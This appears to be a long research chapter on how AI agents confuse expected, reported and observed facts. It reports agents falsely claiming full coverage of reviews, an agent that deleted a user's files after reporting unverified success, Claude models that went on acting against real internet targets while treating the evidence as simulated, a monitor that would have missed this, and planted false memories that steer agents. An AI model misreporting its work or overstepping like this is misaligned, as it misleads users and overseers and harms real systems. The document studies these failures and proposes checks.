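The benchmark has five tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a check before a software release, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next round of work. Each task has 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects, with 15 defects in all. The prompts ask the agent to report how it scoped its review. Twelve models from mid-2026 did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. For the eight commercial models, every task's files fit within the context window, so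 a lack of space doesn't explain unread files.

A file counts as touched if the agent received a tool result containing at least one line that appears in no other file. One such line from a keyword search is enough, but the file's name alone is not. Lines read by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) also count. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A language model judged that what the agent told the user about its coverage was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

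| What happened | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It missed files and disclosed this | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It missed files and didn't disclose this | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It missed files and claimed full coverage | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, and the comparison pools tasks of different difficulty. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of them were working on the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the search was incomplete.

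In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported having read them all in full. In another, Claude Fable 5 claimed a full read of about 100 infrastructure files after opening 78, and the only planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm, was in a file it hadn't opened. A true statement can also leave a gap undisclosed. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent.

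The 80.4% figure counts silence as misleading. That is reasonable when the user has asked about scope, but silence is less clearly misleading than a false statement, so the 52.8% figure is firmer. The judging model gave the same verdict eight times out of eight in 91% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was correct. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore don't measure how often it happens in everyday work, and they don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

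### Sharing the reading among subagents

An obvious response to unread files is to have more agents read them. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
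| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The last two rows together are more favourable to the user, because the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. Delegation made reviews less likely to mislead simply because more of them were complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was even less likely to be told.

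### Stating coverage with the claim

An agent can fix this by recording what it examined and attaching that record to the claim. Instead of "I found no stored card numbers," it would write "I found no stored card numbers in the 41 files I read, and I did not open the other 59." For a search, the record should include the query, the place searched, any limit on results, and the time. Golden and colleagues' completeness statements served the same purpose in a form that a planner could use.

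Agents can state what they have and haven't read. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". But agents often misreport their reading, so a program should compile the record from the tool results. OverclaimBench shows that this is feasible, since its file and line counts involve no model judgement. Smyth and colleagues didn't show agents those counts during the task, so their results don't indicate whether doing so would lead to more reading or more honest reports.

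A coverage record can overstate how much an agent has read. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so counting lines is safer than counting files. The record also needs to include all the relevant places. An agent can read all 100 files in a folder and still miss a defect in the settings of the server that runs them. In one run of the security audit, GPT-5.6-luna read every line and stated that it had no access to the infrastructure and runtime configuration outside the folder.

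Even a full record of what an agent read can't show that it would have noticed a defect. Agents almost never reported a planted defect unless they had read all the lines that revealed it, but when they had read those lines, they still failed to report it 17% of the time. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, some runs read the whole file, restated the faulty step in the correct form they expected to find, and approved the proof. Estimating how often an agent overlooks what it has read requires planting defects and counting how many it reports, and the resulting rate applies only to similar defects.

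## Expected effects mistaken for observed effects

Unlike reading a file, most actions change something, so once an agent has acted, its earlier observations describe the world as it was before. Until the agent looks again, it has only an expected effect, which is what the action should do if it works. An observed effect is a change the agent has detected through a sensor or a tool result. If an agent runs a command to create a folder called "backup", the expected effect is that the folder exists. The agent observes this effect when it lists the parent folder and finds "backup" there.

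Many tools return a message that the command succeeded. This is usually good evidence, but it describes the command rather than the folder, and it can be wrong. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported two such faults. According to *[Windows] Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, if the project's path contained the character "#", the agent's commands returned exit code 0, the standard signal for success, but had no output and no effect. *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, a report by the user reiz_fizz that the company confirmed, describes commands running in a different folder from the one the agent had specified, with a misleading footer on the result that hid the mistake. A harmless command with a known output can expose the first fault, as when "echo test" printed nothing instead of "test".

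### Planning with effects nobody has seen

A planner has to write down effects that nobody has observed. It must predict the state of the world after a robot drives into the next room, for instance, to determine whether the robot could then push a box. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, did this for Shakey, a mobile robot that the institute worked on from 1966 to 1972, according to *Shakey the Robot*. STRIPS described each action by the facts that must be true beforehand, those the action makes false and those it makes true. For example, pushing a box from room 2 to room 1 requires both the robot and the box to be in room 2. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are in room 1.

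While the program is only planning, these changes are hypothetical. The trouble starts if it also applies them to its record of the actual world as soon as it sends a command. "The robot is in room 2" then enters the record whether the robot got through the door or hit the frame, and nothing distinguishes the entry from a fact that came from the camera. (The prediction step of a belief update also records unobserved effects, but as probabilities that the next observation can correct.)

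Shakey's designers didn't rely on the plan alone. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), looking back on the project, describe STRIPS as a plan generator with an accompanying execution monitor, a program that supervises a plan while the robot carries it out. The monitor was PLANEX, the subject of Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. In a later version by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), a "triangle table" recorded which facts the rest of the plan needed at each point. For a plan to fetch a box from the next room, those facts come down to this:

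| Steps left | What has to be true now |
|---|---|
| Drive to room 2, push the box to room 1 | The robot is in room 1 and the box is in room 2 |
| Push the box to room 1 | The robot and the box are both in room 2 |
| None | The box is in room 1 |

Before each action, PLANEX looked for the lowest row in which everything was true and continued from there. If the robot had failed to get through the door, only the top row would fit, so the robot would try the drive again. If somebody had already brought the box, the bottom row would fit and the robot could stop. If no row fitted, STRIPS had to make a new plan. PLANEX needed to check only the effects that the remaining steps depended on.

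But PLANEX compared these rows with the robot's stored record. If the program had already entered "the robot is in room 2" as an expected effect, the middle row would look true, and the robot would try to push a box that was on the other side of a wall. So the monitor could only catch failures that the sensors had entered in the record. Later monitors also depended on what had been entered. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) assumed that new information reached the monitor as logical statements, which avoided the difficult problem of producing them from sensor readings.

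### The Gemini CLI incident

Gemini CLI is a Google program that lets a language model run commands on the user's computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was comparing the program with a rival, Claude Code, in a folder of test projects. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, who had read the transcript, give much the same sequence of events:

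1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder from inside. It proposed to create the new folder and then move the files.
3. It ran a command to create the new folder.
4. It ran commands to move everything there.
5. It listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete.
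6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent tried to move the files back from a folder that wasn't there, and finally told him that it had lost his data.

Some of the usual account comes from the log or Gupta's own search, and some comes only from explanations he or the agent gave afterwards.

| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the create command and then the move commands | The log, as Vanlightly and others describe it |
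| The old folder was empty afterwards | The agent's listing and Gupta's own check |
| The new folder wasn't on the computer | Gupta's own search and the failed attempts to move files back |
| The create command "likely failed silently" | The agent's later explanation |
| The files went to "an unknown location" | The agent's later explanation |
| Each moved file overwrote the one before, leaving only the last | Gupta's later analysis |

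LatestLY reports that Gupta checked the third point by looking on his desktop, searching with the file manager and double-checking the path.

The agent's explanation is weaker evidence. The word "likely" marks it as an inference, which the agent drew from the same transcript that had led it to report success, plus some failed attempts to undo the damage. The explanation may well be right about the folder, but the agent hadn't observed why the command failed, and at the time it hadn't even observed that the command failed.

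The overwriting is in dispute. According to Gupta's analysis, if the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows "move" command renames each file to the folder's name, so each one replaces the last. But he wrote that he had almost no knowledge of how the Windows command line works and had used AI to help write the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, one commenter objected that Windows stops with an error when told to move several files at once to a missing folder. Another pointed out that overwriting should have left a single file with the folder's name, and the log showed none. Nobody in the discussion found an explanation that fitted all the details. We can safely say that the files disappeared after the agent tried to move them into a folder that apparently didn't exist, but not that each one overwrote the last.

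### The check that would have stopped it

If the agent had listed the new folder right after trying to create it, the listing would have failed while every file was still in its old place. This holds whichever account of the "move" command is correct. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta concluded the agent never made this "read-after-write" check. PLANEX's table would also require the check, because the next command needs one effect of the first, that the new folder exists.

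The agent did list the old folder, and it took the result as proof that the move had worked. Suppose that before this listing there was a 95% chance that the files had arrived safely, a 4% chance that they hadn't moved and a 1% chance that they had vanished from both places. An empty old folder rules out only the second possibility, which leaves about a 99% chance of safe arrival and a 1% chance of loss. The listing therefore made the false report look slightly better supported. A check of an effect is useful only to the extent that its result would differ if the effect were missing. Listing the new folder would have distinguished a safe arrival from both failures, since the files would be there only if they had arrived.

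An agent also has to check before it takes the next irreversible step. Listing the new folder after the moves would have revealed the loss only once the files were gone.

Sometimes the agent can build the check into the action. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion showed that if the destination folder is missing and its path ends in a backslash, which marks it as a folder, Windows reports that it can't find the path and moves nothing. This works even if the agent doesn't check for the folder first. Other commands have an option that refuses to overwrite existing files. That option would help in a case like the one in the Cursor report *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, where an agent wrote a renaming script for one kind of shell and ran it in another. The renames overwrote 883 files, and the user found no local snapshots to restore. The folder existed in this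 case, but the script didn't rename the files as expected. To find that out beforehand, the agent would have needed to run the script on copies of a few files and check the resulting names.

### Ignoring an effect in plain view

Gemini CLI's agent didn't look in the right place, but other agents receive the right observation and act as though they hadn't. Wang and colleagues call this observational neglect. In their example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons, "I still need to find a knife". They studied neglect in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household, where it was the main kind of failure in unsuccessful runs, both for agents that were only prompted and for agents with further training.

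To see where the mistake arises, they probed the 100 cases of ignored observations mentioned earlier, which came from two kinds of trained agent. One had learned by imitating expert runs, and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. For each case they wrote a yes-or-no question about the fact that the agent had neglected, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They added the question to the transcript and compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer:

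β = [ℓ(yes | h, q) − ℓ(no | h, q)] − [ℓ(yes | q) − ℓ(no | q)]

Here ℓ is the model's score for a word, h is the transcript so far and q is the question. The second bracket measures how far the model leans towards "yes" without a transcript, and subtracting it removes that bias. Wang and colleagues then reversed the sign of β wherever the true answer was "no", so the result is positive when the model's belief is correct and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how confident the model is.

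They asked each question at three points:

| When they asked | What the transcript contained | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Everything up to the previous observation | Close to neutral |
| After the action | The same, plus the action | Strongly wrong |
| After the observation | The same, plus what the agent then saw | Slightly less wrong |

The agent formed the wrong belief when it acted, before it had received any result, and the contrary observation barely weakened that belief. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Both kinds of agent showed the same pattern. The expectation can also be pessimistic, as in the knife example, where the agent carried on as if its search had failed.

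The last row of the table was largely to be expected, because the researchers picked cases where the agent's next piece of reasoning ignored the observation. Its belief could hardly have been correct at that point. The selection also means that the probes can't show how common belief inertia is. But it didn't determine when the wrong belief formed. On average, the agents neither held it before acting nor formed it while misreading the result.

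The probes do seem to measure something the agents use. In a separate sample of 100 cases, Wang and colleagues compared the answers with the reasoning the agents then wrote. The two agreed in 96% of the cases where the reasoning implied "no" and 92% of those where it implied "yes".

The transcripts were cut to the last two turns to test whether the agents were losing the new observation among hundreds of older lines. The agents still ignored it in 95% of the cases, so shortening an agent's history won't cure the problem, although it may help for other reasons.

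Adding the description of the true state raised the success rate in these cases and also corrected the probed beliefs. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that the wrong belief caused the failures. But such a description can contain more than the agent had observed, so some of the improvement may have come from new information. Repeating only the original observation would have been a stricter test.

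### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues' remedy makes the agent compare what it expected with what it saw before it chooses another action. They call it Estimate-Verify-Update, or EVU. The agent keeps a short written summary of its beliefs, and after each action it works through three stages:

1. Estimate: write down what the last action should have produced.
2. Verify: compare this with the new observation and note any mismatch.
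3. Update: rewrite the belief summary to take account of the comparison.

The agent then chooses its next action from the new summary, without the full record of earlier observations. In the knife example, it would note that it had expected no knife, that there was one on the table, and that it no longer needed to search.

Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction that the agent makes before it processes the new observation. Their formula contradicts this:

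Eₜ ~ π(· | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The language model π generates the estimate Eₜ from the previous belief summary Bₜ₋₁, the last action aₜ₋₁ and the new observation oₜ, so the result is already in its input when it writes down what it expected. The prompt for the household tasks also gives the model the latest results before the questions "What did you expect to see? What did you actually see?" People who already know an outcome tend to misremember what they had expected, and a model could similarly write an "expectation" that matches the result it was given, so that comparing the two would show no mismatch.

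The paper's probes suggest that the observation does leak into the estimate. In the 100 neglect cases, the EVU agent's belief had already moved towards the truth after the estimate stage. A real prediction should not have moved that way, because the ordinary agent's expectations in these cases were strongly wrong. The belief became correct at the verification stage and much more confident after the update, but by then the agent had just written the correct belief into its transcript, so it is unsurprising that its answers matched.

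The agent could easily make the estimate a real prediction by writing it in the same output as the action, before the environment responds. Wang and colleagues compared EVU with methods including VAGEN, which has the agent predict what an action will do before taking it but doesn't make it compare the prediction with the result. EVU did better, but they did not test a version in which the agent does both.

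### What EVU gained

Wang and colleagues tested EVU in ALFWorld, VirtualHome and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. They added EVU to a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, by prompting alone, and to two small Qwen models by training. The table shows success rates without and with EVU on tasks that differed from the training tasks.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
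| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning before actions | 42.3% → 47.6% | 7.2% → 12.8% | 46.0% → 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The usual design for agents, shown in the second row, is to reason before each action, and is called ReAct. Adding EVU to ReAct raised its score by 0.7 to 3.1 points on every test set, including the one with tasks similar to the training ones. The smallest gain is one extra task out of 140, and all six together come to about 16 tasks out of 836. The gains are consistent, but so small that a designer shouldn't expect much from adding EVU to a capable model's prompt. Ordinary reasoning alone was also at least as useful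 as EVU alone, since ReAct without EVU matched or beat the non-reasoning agent with EVU on every test set.

Trained agents gained more, between 1.5 and 31.6 points. The agent that gained the most started at only 13.7%, so it had a lot of room to improve. Each step in its training examples also now spelled out an estimate, a comparison and a belief for the model to imitate. With reinforcement learning, the same model started from a much higher score in ScienceWorld and gained 18 points.

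EVU also replaces the growing transcript with a short summary, which seems to account for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues compared EVU with MEM1, a method that summarises the history but doesn't explicitly compare expectations with results. On the new tasks in ScienceWorld, MEM1 scored 64.9% and EVU 70.8%, while the agent without EVU scored 52.8%. If MEM1 used the same model and training, the summary accounts for about two thirds of EVU's 18-point gain, and estimating and verifying account for at most a third. On the familiar tasks, the summary's share would be about four fifths.

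Two other comparisons favour EVU more clearly. It did better than a variant that made the agent restate the observation before describing its beliefs, so the benefit doesn't come only from repeating the neglected fact. It doesn't come from writing more, either. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 49.8% of tasks with EVU, compared with 46.3% when it had to reflect on its work several times, which took slightly more reasoning text. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, EVU reduced the total text per task by about a quarter, because the shorter input more than made up for the longer output.

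### What simulated households leave out

In these simulations, the agent receives a short, true sentence after every action. If an action is invalid, the sentence is "Nothing happened", which the prompt defines. The agent can therefore verify an action's effect by comparing two pieces of text. A robot that has closed its gripper on a cup gets a camera image in which its own arm may hide the cup, and it must interpret that image as "holding the cup" or "not holding the cup" before it can make the comparison. SIPE's designers set the same problem aside in 1984. Wang and colleagues chose text-only settings to study reasoning separately from perception, and they warn that sparse, noisy or ambiguous feedback could make the agent's belief updates unstable.

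EVU also uses only the observation that the agent happens to receive, and doesn't make the agent choose an action that would reveal whether the effect occurred. An EVU agent in Gemini CLI's position could have estimated that the old folder would be empty, verified that it was empty, and updated its summary to state that the files were in the new folder. It would have needed a separate rule requiring it to check the new folder. This limitation hardly matters in the household simulations, because the feedback after an action nearly always concerns the thing the agent acted on.

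Some effects also take time. An agent that puts a pan of water on a stove and looks immediately will see cold water. It should not conclude that the action failed or that the water has boiled. ScienceWorld's boiling, freezing and plant-growing tasks would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues left them out because the runs were too long.

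## Observed, reported and inferred beliefs

An agent's beliefs can come from observation, from somebody's report, or from inference, which includes the expected effects of the agent's own actions. After the failed move, an agent in Gemini CLI's position might have written "the files are in the new folder" in its notes. If it read that note an hour later, it couldn't tell whether it had listed the new folder, heard this from the user, or inferred it because the old folder was empty. The note lacks provenance, a record of where the belief came from.

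*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. So a log of everything the agent read before acting doesn't show whether the agent had good reason to act.

### Source monitoring in people and models

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for how people work out where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that people judge this from the memory's own qualities. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, explains that memories usually carry no label giving their source, so people go by features such as how much visual detail a memory has.

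Those judgements can be wrong. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it, mistaking their own inference for a report. In another experiment, people who had waited briefly in an office remembered books that weren't there, because they mistook a default assumption about offices for something they had observed.

An LLM agent has an advantage in tracking where its beliefs came from, because its transcript marks which text came from the user, from a tool and from the model, but the model still has to use those marks. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. When asked straight away where the second word came from, the models always recognised their own words. When asked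 after a whole block of pairs, they correctly attributed 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. Without feedback on their answers, they attributed most of their own words to the user. The strongest current models may do much better, but an agent that makes this mistake will treat its guesses as things it was told.

### What a summary erases

When a transcript grows too long, many programs replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can have the same summary, which then can't be used to tell them apart. For example, a robot might see a laptop on the sofa, hear from Bob that the laptop is there, or guess so because Bob usually works there. All three histories can be summarized as "The laptop is on the sofa".

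Summaries often drop clues contained in the original wording. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products casual remarks that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote every remark as a plain fact, while a memory that stored the original words kept the remarks tentative. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) found that in 210 of 381 pairs of statements, models turned wording such as "I am working at Corvida" into "The user works at Corvida", which drops the hint that the job may be temporary. The researchers recommend keeping the user's wording as evidence.

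A summary can also add claims. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that one widely used program wrote for agents working in simulated apps. A judging model searched earlier tool results and the previous summary for the source of each entry. It found none for 3% of identifiers, 68% of open to-do items and 86% of pending user requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded this as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note.

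These percentages overstate the problem for claims about the state of the world, because to-do items are plans that need no observation and the judging model didn't count the user's instructions as a source. The failed runs are better evidence. In 29 of the 35, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the summary. That alone doesn't show the summary was at fault, since an agent working from a summary also follows its entries when it succeeds. But 22 of these 29 entries had no support in the tool results, and another 3 contradicted them. Only those 3 were clearly false claims about the world. In 15 runs, the summary had changed the meaning of the task.

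Min and Chen's remedy is to delete every entry without a source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) suggests a milder remedy: describing carried-over statements in the text after compaction as earlier claims rather than verified facts. That would warn the agent about all of them equally, so it still couldn't tell the sighting of the laptop from the guess.

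### How ObsMem records a laptop

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, describe ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that labels information when it first stores it. It works like this:

1. **The observer gate** checks who could perceive an event. If the robot couldn't, ObsMem stores nothing. If it could, ObsMem stores the event as observed. When the event is a person speaking, ObsMem also stores what the person said as a report.
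2. **The event track** keeps all these records and never overwrites them.
3. **The state track** holds facts such as "laptop, location, sofa", each with its provenance and time. It keeps old values but treats the most recent one as current.
4. **The belief track** labels each fact by how far the robot can rely on it.

(A further track holds commitments, such as reminders and promises.) The belief track uses the first label in this table that fits:

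| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | Some evidence contradicts the fact |
| Uncertain | Many later events could have changed it, or a smaller number involving several people |
| Stale | At least one later event could have changed it, or the robot didn't observe the fact itself |
| Fresh | None of the above |

Suppose Bob says that the laptop is on the sofa. The robot has observed Bob speaking, but his report is its only evidence of where the laptop is. ObsMem stores the report and labels the location stale. The robot then sees the laptop on the table, so the table becomes the current location. Bob's report stays in the event track, so the robot can still answer "Who said it was on the sofa?" Later, Bob enters the room while the robot is elsewhere. ObsMem can then label the location uncertain, because Bob may have moved the laptop.

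### Results on WorldLines

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, also called WorldLines, to test such systems. It consists of simulated household histories that run over several days. On 310 questions about them, a judging model gave ObsMem an average score of 0.713 out of 1, compared with 0.575 for the best of four other memory systems. On 21 planning tasks, ObsMem scored 0.684 and that other system scored 0.542.

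Much of the advantage seems to come from finding the right event. The records ObsMem retrieved covered 54% of the events needed for an answer, compared with 38% for the next best system. In one history, Bob set a coffee timer to 04:00 by mistake and the robot corrected it to 07:00. Another system gave Bob's mistaken setting as 08:30, his usual weekend time. ObsMem gave the correct time because it had kept every timer setting in order, and the distinction between observations and reports played no part.

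Zhang and colleagues tested what four components contributed by removing them one at a time on 62 questions. Hiding the belief labels from the model that wrote the answers lowered the score from 0.699 to 0.651, the smallest drop of the four. Six of the questions involved something that happened out of the robot's sight. Hiding the labels lowered the score on these six from 0.278 (5 of 18 possible points) to zero, as did removing the step that selects evidence. Six questions are too few to show that the labels help with hidden changes. None of the four variants removed the observer gate or the distinction between observed and reported beliefs.

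### The newest fact and the changes nobody saw

ObsMem chooses the current value by time alone:

Ŝₜ(i, a) = the fact f in Hₜ(i, a) with the latest time τ(f)

Here i is the object, a is a property such as location, and Hₜ(i, a) is the list of values recorded so far. The paper describes actions as the source of these facts, but each fact has a provenance field, and the "stale" rule covers facts that the robot didn't observe. So reports can apparently enter the list too. If the robot sees the laptop on the table and Bob phones a minute later to say it is on the sofa, the sofa becomes the current location. Keeping reports out would be no better, because the robot would then ignore Bob when he phones to say he has just moved the laptop.

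A belief state can weigh the report instead. Suppose that Bob says "sofa" 90% of the time when the laptop is there and 2% of the time when it isn't. What the robot should conclude from his call depends on how sure it was beforehand:

| Last sighting on the table | Before the call: table / sofa / elsewhere | After the call: table / sofa / elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One minute ago | 99% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 81% / 18% / under 1% |
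| This morning | 90% / 5% / 5% | 28% / 70% / 2% |

The report is the newest fact in both rows, but it should change the robot's best guess only in the second.

Counting changes is also a problem. The "uncertain" rule has to count events that could have changed a fact out of the robot's sight, such as Bob entering the room, but the gate stores nothing about events the robot didn't perceive. In the simulated households, a program could take the count from a log that lists every event and who perceived it. A real robot has no such log. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the rule gets a count of events that the gate excludes, though they acknowledge that a real robot's perception software would have to supply the information about who saw what. The robot could perhaps count indirect signs, such as seeing Bob walk towards the room.

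The labels also group together things that an agent should treat differently. "Stale" covers both an old observation and a report that Bob made ten seconds ago, and the robot would have to check the provenance field to tell them apart. The gate has no label for inference, although a language model later adds its own summaries and facts to ObsMem's tracks. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) has five labels for a record's origin, including one for inferred items.

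### MEMIR and claims with quotations behind them

ObsMem records who observed something, while MEMIR requires every claim to be backed by a piece of source text. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed MEMIR to stop agents from confusing evidence, search aids and conclusions, which a plain-text memory stores in the same form. They call this confusion provenance-role collapse in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*.

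MEMIR stores three main kinds of item. Spans are exact quotations from the conversation. Cues, such as names and dates, help with searching. Claims are factual statements written by a language model, and only claims count as facts. Each claim must link to at least one span. When a search finds a span or a cue, MEMIR looks up the claims linked to it and discards the result if there are none. The model that writes the answer receives the claims and their evidence, with instructions to say when the evidence is insufficient.

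On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best rival. On the questions a system should decline to answer, it scored 37.5, compared with 25 for the best rival. On LoCoMo, another conversation benchmark, it led on three of the four question types, but on questions that combine several facts it scored 70.2 to the best rival's 74.8 with the smaller of two models.

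These benchmarks treat the conversation as true and test whether a memory matches what people said. If Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, MEMIR can store "The laptop is on the sofa" as a fact supported by a valid quotation. The quotation guards against claims the model invents, but not against Bob's mistakes. ObsMem would at least mark the statement as a report.

A link to a quotation doesn't guarantee that the quotation supports the claim. Zhu and Wu's system can cite only records it has opened, and they describe fabrication as "structurally excluded". A program can check whether the system opened a record, but somebody still has to judge whether the record supports the answer.

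### A report that outweighed observation

In a set of cybersecurity tests, Claude models received instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. So the models had a report from a normally reliable source and many tool results that conflicted with it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines how the models interpreted this conflict.

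Investigators showed tool results from one run to separate copies of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, one result at a time and without the earlier transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results were signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described only three results, about 1%, that way. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and hadn't addressed whether the rest were real or simulated. It took some signs that the system was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

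A second, internal model did test whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model took only 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while separate copies of it took 66% that way.

The comparison makes the error look somewhat larger than it was. The investigators asked the copies directly, whereas the original models had to raise the question themselves. The original models also had an instruction about a simulation, which gave them good reason to demand stronger evidence. But they should have combined the evidence. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. It should end up only 29% sure. If it instead weighs each sign separately against the original 99%, it will remain 97% sure every time. And if it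 assumes that a good enough simulation could produce any sign, no observation can change its estimate.

The models' behaviour may have involved more than a mistake about whether the target was real. When investigators edited Mythos 5's transcript to strengthen the signs that it was, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose at one point from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. Compaction, in which the program condenses the transcript, also affected the model's statements. Acknowledgements of possible real-world effects had fallen to almost nothing, then jumped to about 40% of answers after the second compaction.

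Indirect signs that the host was live on the public internet had not stopped Mythos 5. After investigators added a line to a tool result stating this outright, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

Anthropic made a related mistake in its first account, in July, which stated that the models had acted as they did because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on what the models had written in their reasoning, and now says it should have avoided such strong claims on that basis. One of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it likewise relied on the model's account and concluded that nothing real was at stake.

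### Planted and relayed reports

An attacker can exploit an agent that doesn't separate reports from observations by putting a false statement where the agent will read and store it. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), such an entry can take effect long after the session that produced it. By then the agent has lost the context that might have made the statement look suspicious.

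Kwon tested whether naming a claim's source would help. An agent had to decide whether to grant access requests, and its memory contained a false claim that Alice had administrator clearance. The table shows how often five models from 2024 to 2026 wrongly granted a request under each wording of the claim.

| Wording in memory | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
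| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

Attributing the claim to a user made a marked difference to only one model. The agents mostly went by how confident the wording was, which an attacker can choose. In a related test, a separate "unverified" tag on a confident claim had no effect on two of the five models. Telling the agents not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also look Alice up in a staff directory, this second source led them to make every decision correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong.

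Unverified claims can also spread without an attacker. When a subagent tells the main agent that all the tests pass, the main agent has only a report, even if the subagent watched the tests run. The main agent's software may still record the message as an observation, as it does with any tool result. It is safer for the software to pass the test output itself to the main agent.

Repetition can make a weak claim look strong. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes the mistake of concluding from repeated timeouts that a web service has failed. Suppose the agent writes this conclusion in shared notes, and two other agents repeat it in their reports. The agent in charge now has three statements that agree, but all three rest on one inference. It can discover this only if each statement is linked to the evidence it came from.

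### What a provenance label leaves open

A correctly labeled claim can still be false. The robot that returned to the swapped cans had observed a can on the left, but its report about the smell was false. A label only helps the agent know what kind of error to look for, such as a faulty sensor, a mistaken or dishonest speaker, or a bad step in its own reasoning.

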